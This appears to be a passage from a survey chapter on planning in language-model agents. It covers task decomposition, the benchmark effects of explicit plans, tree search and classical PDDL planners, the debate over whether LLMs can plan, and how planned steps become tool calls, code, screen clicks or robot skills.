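Many agents combine the two orders by keeping a rough plan and working out the details later. In Nguyen and Shareghi's STEP, the planner reads the history of the run each time and either refines the current subtask or sets the next one. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes GoalAct, which has one planner for the main milestones and separate executors for the work on each. Such an agent could keep "gather the facts, prepare the claim, submit" as its plan throughout and add a step when the email arrives.

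In ADaPT, a method from 2023, an executor first tries the whole task. If it fails, a planner divides the task into smaller ones, and the same procedure applies to each, down to a set depth. If the agent can't attach the hotel receipt, for example, the planner might split that step into converting the file and uploading it, and leave the flight entry whole. Easy tasks therefore need little planning. But the method depends on detecting failure, so it wouldn't split a step in which the agent entered a wrong amount and the form accepted it.

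A lead agent can also hand subtasks to others. ReAcTree does this recursively, with sub-agents that can have sub-agents of their own. In Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), *LongHorizon-Harness*, the lead agent is a manager that has no access to the computer and keeps a record of what the task requires and what is done. Each round has three stages:

1. The manager picks one unfinished requirement and writes a contract with a goal, acceptance criteria and limits.
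2. An executor with a fresh context carries out the contract and reports back.
3. An auditor, which can look but not change anything, checks the result. The manager updates its record from the audit, not from the executor's report.

For the hotel, the contract might require an entry of at most $500 a night including tax, with the receipt attached. The manager plans only one subtask ahead, but it compares its record with the original goal every time.

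Ma and colleagues tested the design with Qwen 3.7-Plus in all three roles and Claude Code as the executor's harness. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix desktop applications with the command line, the success rate rose from 51.8% with Claude Code alone to 80.7% with the design. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which uses only the command line, it rose from 69.7% to 77.2%. The design used 2.3 times as many tokens as Claude Code alone on WeaveBench and 24% fewer on Terminal-Bench.

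With Claude Opus 4.7, the design with a manager completed 12 of 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, while the agent without one completed 7. This comparison is less even, because the agent without the manager took one screen action at a time, while the new design could also use the command line. None of the tests separates the benefit of delegation from the benefits of fresh contexts or the audit, so they are evidence for the whole design, not for decomposition alone.

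### What explicit plans add to newer models

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning tasks, while the leading models of 2025 wrote valid plans of several hundred steps. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that reasoning models now do part of the search for a plan themselves. If so, a separate planning step might be redundant, though studies from 2026 suggest that this depends on what the step adds.

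In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) measured how a plan affects Qwen3-Coder-30B, a coding model not trained in long reasoning. They ran it in Claude Code on the 500 software faults in SWE-bench Verified and varied only the source of the plan.

| Source of the plan | Faults repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8 |
| The same model | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2–56.0 |
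| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 |

Sonnet's plans raised a weaker model's score by 15 points, a gain that Thangarajah and colleagues attribute entirely to the quality of the plans. The planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before writing a plan, so a good plan may also have included the location of the fault. In two other harnesses, the weaker model gained less than two points from its own plans.

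They then trained the model on 576 successful runs by a stronger model, each with a plan followed by the repair. The trained model repaired 52.8% of the faults without a written plan and 55.8% with its own. In Claude Code, training raised the repair rate by more than a written plan had, and the plan still added three percentage points. They trained no comparison model on runs without plans, so some of the improvement may come from general practice with the harness.

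Most coding harnesses include a short plan written by their developers: find the fault, reproduce it with a test, repair it, and check the repair. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) removed or changed this plan in 21,120 runs. Without it, GPT-5 mini and the coding model Devstral-small did only slightly worse, because they mostly followed a similar routine anyway. Success fell more for DeepSeek V3 and R1, which often went straight from reading the code to editing it. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all four models, which suggests that the plan's influence partly fades as the context grows.

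Liu and colleagues also found that an incomplete plan can be worse than none. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out the final check, even though it usually checked its work when it had no plan. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are less informative because, when the plan left out the reproduction step, the model produced malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 tasks, which is more a formatting problem than a planning problem.

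An agent can ignore a plan that is only written in its prompt. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared such plans with ones that the harness enforces, using three mid-range open models on four benchmarks. The table gives the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in percent. WebArena and Mind2Web both test work on websites.

| Benchmark | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Enforced: fixed plan | Enforced: plan revised after each step | Enforced: lead agent and workers |
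|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 63.3 | 84.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 44.2 |
| WebArena | 45.5 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 38.9 | 53.7 |
| Mind2Web | 5.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

Putting a plan in the prompt made little difference. A lead agent with workers helped on three of the four benchmarks, and on SWE-bench Verified it also beat having no plan with the other two models, by 15 to 16 points. Enforcement alone was not enough, since on WebArena the fixed and the revised plans both did worse than no plan. (A fourth design, which tries several plans and keeps the best run, belongs with the search methods of the next section.)

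Plans in the prompt had a weak effect partly because agents often didn't follow them. Depending on the model and benchmark, 12% to 68% of runs carried out the planned steps in order, and the share fell as plans got longer. These figures are rough, because the program that checked the order agreed only moderately with human readers, who also agreed only moderately with each other. Departing from a plan isn't always a mistake. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing easy faults and to follow the full plan on harder ones.

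The models were also poor at choosing how to plan. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose its own design for each ALFWorld task, it succeeded 72.1% of the time, less than if it had always used a lead agent with workers. For now, a developer who tests a few designs on typical tasks will probably choose better than the model.

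## How plans are searched and checked

With most of the methods described so far, an agent follows one plan at a time and finds a mistake only when something fails. It can instead compare several candidate plans before it acts, or have a program check one.

### Sampling and voting

Self-consistency takes the most common answer from *k* sampled chains of thought:

```
(zᵢ, yᵢ)  ~  π( · | x)        for i = 1, …, k
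answer    =  argmax  #{ i : yᵢ = y }
                y
```

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a chain and *y* is the answer at its end. Suppose an agent has to work out how much of the hotel bill the researcher can claim under the cap of $500 a night. Five chains end in $2,000, $2,000, $2,353.99, $2,000 and $1,846, so the agent enters $2,000, the most common answer. The chain that ended in $2,353.99 left out the cap, and the one that ended in $1,846 used the price of the room without taxes and fees.

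Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one. With two possible answers and independent chains that are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 68% of the time. If each chain is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time. Chains can also share a mistake. If the cap has dropped out of the context window, all five will probably give $2,353.99 as the answer.

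Voting is hard to apply to whole plans, because two good plans may have the agent open the same documents in a different order and so count as different answers. Voting also compares only finished reasoning chains, so a chain that starts badly still runs to the end.

### Searching a tree

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, proposed a method that compares unfinished solutions. (Yao also led the ReAct study.) One of their test problems was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic, using each exactly once, to make 24. Each thought is one equation, and a state consists of the problem and the thoughts so far. The breadth-first version of the search works as follows:

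1. Start with the problem as the only state.
2. For each current state, have the model propose *k* next thoughts.
3. Have the model rate every new state. In the Game of 24, it judges whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24: "sure", "maybe" or "impossible".
4. Keep the *b* best states and discard the others.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree has *T* levels, then have the model write the answer from the best state.

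The tree below starts from 4, 9, 10 and 13, with a branching factor *k* of 3, a depth *T* of 3 and two states kept per level. It shows only one of the six proposals at the last level.

```
4  9  10  13
├─ 13 − 9 = 4        left: 4 4 10      sure
│    ├─ 10 − 4 = 6       left: 4 6         sure
│    │    └─ 4 × 6 = 24      solved
│    ├─ 4 + 4 = 8        left: 8 10        impossible
│    └─ 4 × 4 = 16       left: 10 16       impossible
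├─ 10 − 4 = 6        left: 6 9 13      sure
│    ├─ 13 − 9 = 4       left: 4 6         sure
│    ├─ 6 + 9 = 15       left: 13 15       impossible
│    └─ 13 − 6 = 7       left: 7 9         impossible
└─ 10 × 13 = 130     left: 4 9 130     impossible: pruned
```

The model rates the last branch "impossible" because 4 and 9 cannot bring 130 down to 24, so the program doesn't explore it further. The search needs 5 calls for proposals (1 + 2 + 2), 15 for ratings (3 + 6 + 6) and 1 for the final answer, or 21 in all. A search that kept every state would need 53 calls. Yao and colleagues sampled each rating three times, which would raise the 21 calls to 51.

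A depth-first version follows the most promising state as far as it can. When a state's rating falls below a threshold, the program abandons that branch and returns to an earlier state.

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard games.

| Method | Games solved (%) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Most common answer of 100 chains | 9 |
| At least one correct answer among 100 chains | 49 |
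| Tree search, one state kept per level | 45 |
| Tree search, five states kept per level | 74 |

About 60% of the single chains had failed after the first equation, which explains why comparing first steps helped so much. The third row shows the success rate a perfect checker could achieve by picking a correct answer from the 100 chains whenever there was one. If all games had been equally hard, 100 chains with a 4% success rate would have included a correct one in 98% of games. The actual figure was half that, so for many games sampling more chains was nearly useless. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since reasoning models can try alternatives and undo a bad step within a single chain.

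RAP, short for "Reasoning via Planning", uses the model to predict what each action would lead to. It is one of two methods in the survey by Huang and colleagues that combine a language model with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from game-playing programs. In each round, the program follows the tree to a promising state and adds new actions there. The model predicts their results for some steps ahead, and the program uses the estimated reward to update every state along the path. To choose among actions, a standard rule is

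```
score(a)  =  Q(a) + w · √( ln N / n(a) )
```

*Q*(*a*) is the average reward from action *a* so far, *n*(*a*) is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the number of visits to the current state. The weight *w* determines how much the search favours actions it has rarely tried. With *w* = 1, an action that averaged 0.6 over eight tries scores 1.14, and one that averaged 0.5 over two tries scores 1.57. The search tries the second action next, because two tries are little evidence of how good it is.

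By predicting outcomes, an agent can explore steps it could not undo, such as submitting an expense claim. But if the model wrongly predicts that the finance office will pay the whole hotel bill, further rounds of search reinforce the mistake. Huang and colleagues also warn that searching can take a lot of computation, and they doubt that models rank plans reliably.

### Translating the task for a classical planner

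Classical planners are programs that search for a valid sequence of actions in a formally described world. They usually read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file lists the types of object, the relations between them and the possible actions, and a task file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* uses the example of a truck that can drive between connected cities. In PDDL, the action looks like this:

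```
(:action drive
  :parameters    (?t - truck  ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition  (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect        (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from))))
```

The preconditions for driving a truck from one city to another require the truck to be in the first city and a road to connect the two. The effects add the fact that the truck is in the second city and delete the fact that it is in the first. If the truck and a package are in Paris and the goal is to have the package in London, a planner can find a plan to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

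To decide which states to explore first, many planners estimate the distance to the goal by assuming that actions never delete a fact. After driving between Paris and London, the truck would then be in both cities at once, which makes the problem much easier to solve. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested one such estimate on three kinds of problem. The estimate needed no training and ranked problems in nearly the same order as the length of their shortest plans, with an average correlation of 0.93. Tree of Thoughts gets its ratings from a language model, which makes them slower and less reliable, but they also work for problems that nobody has formalised.

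LLM+P combines the two kinds of program. The language model translates a description in ordinary language into PDDL, and the planner Fast Downward then finds the plan, so any errors are likely to come from the translation. If the model leaves the hotel cap out of the PDDL, the planner returns a valid plan for the wrong problem. Huang and colleagues describe a related method, LLM+PDDL, in which a person checks the translation before the planner runs. Another method, LLM-DP, updates the PDDL when the environment returns new information and then plans again. An agent with the travel claim would need to do something similar, since it doesn't know most of the facts until it opens the documents.

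A language model can also write a program that solves a whole class of planning problems. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), such programs solved 563 problems, compared with 557 for LAMA, an established planner. They did very poorly in some domains the model had not understood.

### Letting a checker return errors

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, let the language model propose the plan and leave the checking to other programs, which they call critics:

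1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. Each critic checks one aspect, such as preconditions, timing or the user's preferences.
3. If the plan fails, the model receives the criticism and writes another candidate.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes every critic or the system runs out of attempts.

A critic might report, "Step 2 fails because the truck is in Paris but the package is in Lyon." Unlike voting, checking with critics needs only one correct candidate. If the critics are correct and cover every requirement, any plan that passes is valid. But the system can find only plans that the model proposes.

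In earlier tests, LLM-Modulo systems solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems and 70% of a set of delivery problems. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) report in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that adding an outside checker also improved OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series.

Checking can begin while the model is still reasoning. *SafeInferCom* (2026), a system for planning robot tasks, pauses the model and has it write the plan implied by its reasoning so far. A formal checker classifies this plan as valid, safe but short of the goal, or unsafe, and identifies the first failing step. The system then deletes the trial plan and resumes the reasoning from the saved state, so checking alone doesn't affect the result. It can also use the checker's classification to intervene.

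Writing the critics can take a lot of work. For the travel claim, a few lines of code can check that the hotel amount is at most $500 times the number of nights. A program that decides whether a dinner was a business expense is much harder to write, and using a language model instead doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

### The argument that language models cannot plan

Kambhampati and colleagues, who proposed LLM-Modulo, also made the broader claim that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own. They said a model mostly retrieves and adapts plans from its training data, which they call "approximate retrieval". One of their reasons is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token. That argument applies when a model writes a hard plan in a single pass, but not when it works the plan out in a long chain of thought.

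They also distinguish knowledge about planning from the ability to produce a plan that works. A model can write an outline for a wedding that seems sensible even though two steps need the same room at the same time. They argue that many reported successes involved tasks whose steps hardly interfered with one another, or relied on people to repair the plans. They criticize Tree of Thoughts on similar grounds, since Yao and colleagues had designed its prompts separately for each problem.

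Models might improve their plans by criticising their own work if they could recognise bad plans. Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions to a puzzle similar to map colouring than at finding them. Self-criticism lowered its score because the model rejected correct solutions and ended with wrong ones.

Much of their evidence comes from PlanBench, which Valmeekam (2022) built to separate planning from recall. In its best-known part, Blocksworld, a model must find a series of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Two other versions disguise the same problems by renaming the actions and relations, one with misleading words and the other with random strings. The names make no difference to a classical planner. A model that works from the rules should also be able to solve the disguised problems, whereas one that recalls familiar solutions should fail.

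Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used 600 problems with three to five blocks. The table shows the percentage solved without a worked example in the prompt.

| Solver | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6 | 0.8 | – |
| o1-preview (reasoning model) | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
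| Fast Downward | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The results for the older models strongly support Kambhampati and colleagues. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems, even when the prompt explained which misleading name stood for which ordinary one. o1-preview's success is much harder to explain by retrieval, since earlier models solved none of the problems with random strings.

Still, o1-preview solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which needed at least 20 moves. When no plan existed, its output correctly stated this in only 27% of cases and gave an impossible plan in 54%. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $0.44 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

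### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Apple researchers revived the dispute with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only the top disk of a stack can move, and a larger disk may never lie on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

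Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking solved nearly all towers of five disks (31 moves) but began to fail at about eight (255 moves). Beyond that, its accuracy soon fell to almost zero, and other models showed the same pattern. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models face a fundamental limit.

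Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that some of the failures came from how the tests were designed and scored. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river by boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, but the study counted these cases as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the answers could exceed the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.

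The output limit matters less than this suggests. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a full answer takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for twelve and 82,000 for thirteen. A 64,000-token limit therefore rules out thirteen disks but not eight. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they cut their answers short. But stopping early can't explain the wrong moves. Shojaee and colleagues report in the revised version of their paper that the first error with eight disks typically came at around move 40. The revised version also omits towers of more than twelve disks and the unsolvable crossings.

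Two other studies tested this explanation. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), the models had 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and never ran out, which suggests that length was not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, but it still struggled from about eight disks. Their River Crossing results confirmed Lawsen's objection. When given only solvable puzzles, the model handled even 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

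Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would solve the puzzle with 15 disks. The models succeeded in most of a small number of trials, using fewer than 5,000 tokens for a solution of 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that such a well-known program shows little about reasoning. But writing a program is the sensible way to do the task for an agent that can run code. The models evidently knew the method but made mistakes when they wrote out the moves themselves.

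Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that accuracy can drop suddenly on long tasks without a breakdown in reasoning, because small errors in the attention mechanism add up until the model picks a wrong token. Their formula has only two adjustable numbers and predicts accuracy close to 100% on short tasks, followed by a steep fall as tasks get longer. It fitted most of their results from eight repetitive tasks and three models. If they are right, checking individual steps should help. Another system has since solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes over a million moves, by using separate model calls and a vote for each move.

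Newer models also fail at different difficulty levels depending on the puzzle. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of their Tower of Hanoi test, while Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed it. On logic puzzles that require a consistent set of true and false values, GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to level six, while most of the others failed from level three. The researchers did not raise the token limits for harder levels, so some of these failures may have occurred because the models ran out of tokens.

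### Newer models on harder planning problems

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* provides the best evidence about planning itself. It compared language models with classical planners on 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models worked without tools, and the classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. A separate program checked every plan.

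| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner, competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, and it solved only 14 fewer when the names were random. In four of the eight domains, its reasoning showed that it had often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, which might have helped it recall a solution method. But in the four domains it did not recognise, it still solved only seven fewer tasks in total with random names.

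Gemini 3.1 Pro's performance varied by type of task. It solved 44 of 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, while the best planner solved 31. On tasks about coordinating planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16 and the best planner solved 34.

Other recent studies found more serious weaknesses. When Debnath and colleagues renamed all the relations in Blocksworld problems but left the problems otherwise unchanged, the share of valid plans from the model they tested fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model wrote more malformed or impossible actions and never refused to answer. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025), OpenAI's o3 had to choose the next step of a proof. It did no better than guessing when it needed to look 300 or more steps ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

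Language models can now plan, though these weaknesses limit how far they can do so reliably. The claim that they can't plan at all fitted the models of 2023 and early 2024, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 231 hard tasks with meaningless names, which is planning by any practical standard. Stronger models have followed it, so its results probably understate what is possible now.

Kambhampati and colleagues' argument for outside checkers has held up much better. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, and a user without a checker could not have been sure which of its plans were valid. When a task has a complete formal description, a classical planner also needs far less computation, often only seconds on an ordinary processor, and some planners can guarantee the shortest plan. A language model is more useful when the task comes as emails, receipts and a guideline, and a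 checker can still test its plan against any rules that someone has written as code.

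## How a step becomes an action

A plan is still only text after it has passed every check. The step "Attach the hotel receipt" doesn't specify which program to use, which file to pick or where on the form the receipt belongs.

### From a planned step to a tool call

Suppose the expense system in the travel claim offers tools that an agent can call. The description of one tool might read:

```
attach_file
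  claim    text            number of the claim
  line     whole number    the expense that the file supports
  path     text            location of the file
```

The planned step then becomes an action in five stages:

1. The model chooses an operation, here `attach_file` and not `submit_claim`.
2. It fills in the arguments. The hotel is line 3 of claim C-118, and the receipt is in a folder. If the receipt is still in an email, the agent has to save it first.
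3. The harness checks the call against the description.
4. The harness runs the call.
5. The harness adds the result to the context, for example "hotel.pdf attached to line 3".

For the first two stages, the model writes:

```
{"name": "attach_file",
 "arguments": {"claim": "C-118", "line": 3, "path": "receipts/hotel.pdf"}}
```

Zhou and colleagues describe the protocols behind such calls as machine-readable contracts. A fixed format specifies how the model should call each service and lets the harness reject a malformed call before executing it.

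An agent's action space is the set of operations it can perform. Agents can act through structured calls, program code, a mouse and keyboard, or a robot's built-in skills.

| Action space | Example of an action | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Structured tool calls | `attach_file` with three arguments | Wrong tool or wrong argument |
| Program code | A loop that attaches every receipt | A bug that stops the script or affects every item |
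| Mouse and keyboard | A click at (3024, 652) | A click on the neighbouring button |
| A robot's named skills | "Pick up the sponge" | A step that is physically impossible at the moment |

### Wrong tools and wrong arguments

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts faulty calls by where software can detect them. The first five rows below apply its classes to the travel claim. The last row shows a mistake that *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) classifies as an argument error.

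| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool doesn't exist | `attach_receipt` | A check against the list of tools |
| An argument is missing or invented | No line number | A check against the tool's description |
| A value has the wrong type | Line "hotel" | A check against the tool's description |
| The call is valid but not allowed yet | `submit_claim` before the review | A rule about permissions |
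| The arguments belong to another tool | `replace_file` with the arguments for `attach_file` | A format check, unless the arguments happen to fit both tools |
| The value is wrong | Line 2, which is the flight | Only a check of the content |

Errors in the form of a tool call, such as wrong types and invented parameters, are now less common than choosing the wrong tool or making redundant calls, according to *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026). Models also differed in how readily they acted. In the benchmark's error analysis, refusals were 24.6% and wrong tool choices 8.0% for Gemini 2.0 Thinking, compared with 3.7% and 24.1% for Grok-4. Both are older models, but an agent that acts more readily will still act wrongly more often unless it gets better at choosing.

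*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes NoisyToolBench, a 2024 test with ambiguous instructions. When a required value was missing, models tended to make one up instead of asking for it. On the expense form, an invented cost centre with the right number of digits would pass every format check.

### Program code as the action

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, proposed that agents act by writing Python. In their method, CodeAct, an interpreter runs the code and returns its output or error message as the next observation. If the agent has already matched each receipt to a line on the form, it can attach all of them with one action:

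```
for line, receipt in matches.items():
    attach_file(claim="C-118", line=line, path=receipt)
```

Variables carry results from one operation to the next, and the agent can use existing software packages as tools. Models' training data also contains far more code than examples of any special format for tool calls.

One study compared code with structured calls and plain-text commands on 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 52.4% with structured calls and 53.7% with text, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. Code had the highest or joint-highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models. No open model of the time solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

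Most current models handle both code and structured calls well. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 309 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Eleven of them did at least as well with code as with structured calls. The table shows accuracy in percent for six models, with margins of error of about four to six points.

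| Model | Structured calls | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 scored 20 to 27 points lower with code, mostly because they wrote the symbol for a line break where the script needed an actual line break. GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was large partly because it scored low with structured calls, and its score with code is about the same as GPT-4o's without code.

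Code had a clearer advantage over structured calls in chains of 12 or more calls, where it was 18.8 points more accurate. When a task needed more than about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped making structured calls, but its code still made all 100 calls in the largest test. However, the tools in this study were dummies that only recorded their arguments. The models had to work out intermediate values themselves, so the study measured how well they wrote calls, not how well they used tool outputs.

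With real tools, a script can do more damage than a single call before the agent sees any result. If the third of five attachments fails, the loop may stop with two receipts attached, and running it again would attach those two again. If `matches` pairs the receipts with the wrong lines, every attachment is wrong. An agent that makes one call at a time might notice the mistake after the first attachment.

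### Clicking on a screenshot

Many applications have no tools for agents, so the agent has to use the screen as a person would. It has only a few operations (click, type, scroll, press a key), but a click requires screen coordinates. Finding the coordinates for a description such as "the attach button" is called grounding.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Lens*, give the usual definition. From a screenshot *I* and an instruction *g*, the model predicts a point *p*, which counts as correct if it lies inside the target's box *b**:

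```
p = (x, y) = G(I, g),        correct if p ∈ b*
```

Suppose the screen is 3840 pixels wide and 2160 high. The attach button covers *x* = 3012 to 3036, and a delete button beside it covers 3040 to 3064. Before the model sees the screenshot, the harness shrinks it to 1280 by 720, so the attach button is only 8 pixels wide, with its centre at *x* = 1008. If the model answers 1014, the harness multiplies by 3 and clicks the delete button at *x* = 3042. The model may have recognised the right button but given a position six pixels from its centre in the smaller image.

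The harness also has to interpret the model's coordinates on the right scale. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark with Android screenshots, prompts Claude for positions in a 705 by 1567 frame, UI-TARS for actual pixels, and most other models for positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid. On that grid, the attach button is at about *x* = 788. If the harness treated this number as pixels, it would click in the left quarter of the screen.

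ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding in professional software. *GUI-Libra* (2026) reports that the benchmark has 1,555 tasks and screenshots of up to 5120 by 2880 pixels. Fu and colleagues compared direct clicks with a method that zooms in step by step. Before the model looks for the target, other programs list the text and controls on the screen with their positions. The model then chooses regions to enlarge until it can propose a click. It checks each proposed region and click on a marked image, and returns to the full screen if it rejects one.

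| Model | Direct click, correct (%) | Stepwise zooming, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | not listed |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.5 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8 | 87.9 |

Gemma's jump suggests that weaker models can often identify the control an instruction refers to but can't locate it precisely. Icons remain harder to hit than text. With zooming, GPT-5.5 hit 94.2% of text targets and 77.8% of icons.

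Zooming takes several model calls per click. *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra calls by training a model to read the screenshot at its original resolution and predict the click in a single pass. The model was correct 83.8% of the time on average across four benchmarks and took 0.43 seconds per target. Another approach is to number the controls that a detection program finds and have the model pick a number, but then the agent can't click on anything the program missed.

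A format check cannot catch a misplaced click, because every point on the screen is a valid place to click. The agent can discover the mistake only from the next screenshot.

### Fitting free text to permitted actions

A robot or a simulated household usually accepts only a fixed list of actions, while a language model may phrase a step in any number of ways. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, matched the model's phrases to the list by meaning. Their simulator, VirtualHome, allowed 47,522 combinations of an action and its objects. For each step, the program sampled several phrases *â* from the model and chose the permitted action

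```
a*  =  argmax  [ max  cos( f(â), f(a) )  +  β·P(â) ]
          a       â
```

Here *f* gives the embedding of a text, cos is cosine similarity, and *P* is the average log probability that the model gave to the words of its phrase. The weight β sets how much *P* counts. For example, "open TV" should become "switch on TV". The program added the permitted action to the prompt in place of the model's own phrase, so the next step followed from an action the simulator could perform. If no action on the list was close enough, the program ended the plan.

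The whole procedure, which also chose a similar worked example for the prompt, raised the share of plans the simulator could run from 18% to 79% for the coding model Codex and from 8% to 73% for GPT-3. But human judges found fewer of the plans correct, with the share falling from 78% to 66% for GPT-3. The program handled compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste" badly, and it sometimes ended a plan too early. The simulator's limits also lowered the share judged correct, since the judges accepted only 70% of the plans people had written for it.

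Matching by meaning also ignores the current situation. "Pick up the sponge" may exactly match an action on the list even when the sponge is in another room.

### Usefulness times chance of success

Google's kitchen robot SayCan added the missing information. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave each of the robot's skills two scores and multiplied them:

```
next skill  =  argmax   p(skill | instruction, earlier steps)  ×  p(success | skill, current state)
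```

The first score comes from the language model, which rates the description of every available skill as a continuation of the plan. Because it doesn't write steps freely, it can't name a skill that the robot lacks. The second score comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. The network's predicted reward is therefore an estimate of the skill's chance of success, given what the camera shows.

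Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is on a distant counter.

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Go to the counter | 0.3 | 0.9 | **0.27** |

The language model rates picking up the sponge higher, but the robot goes to the counter and then scores the skills again. With the sponge in view, the chance of picking it up might be 0.8, so that skill scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the robot picks up the sponge. However, the rule doesn't look ahead. It doesn't account for the fact that going to the counter makes the sponge reachable, so the language model has to rate that step as useful from the start.

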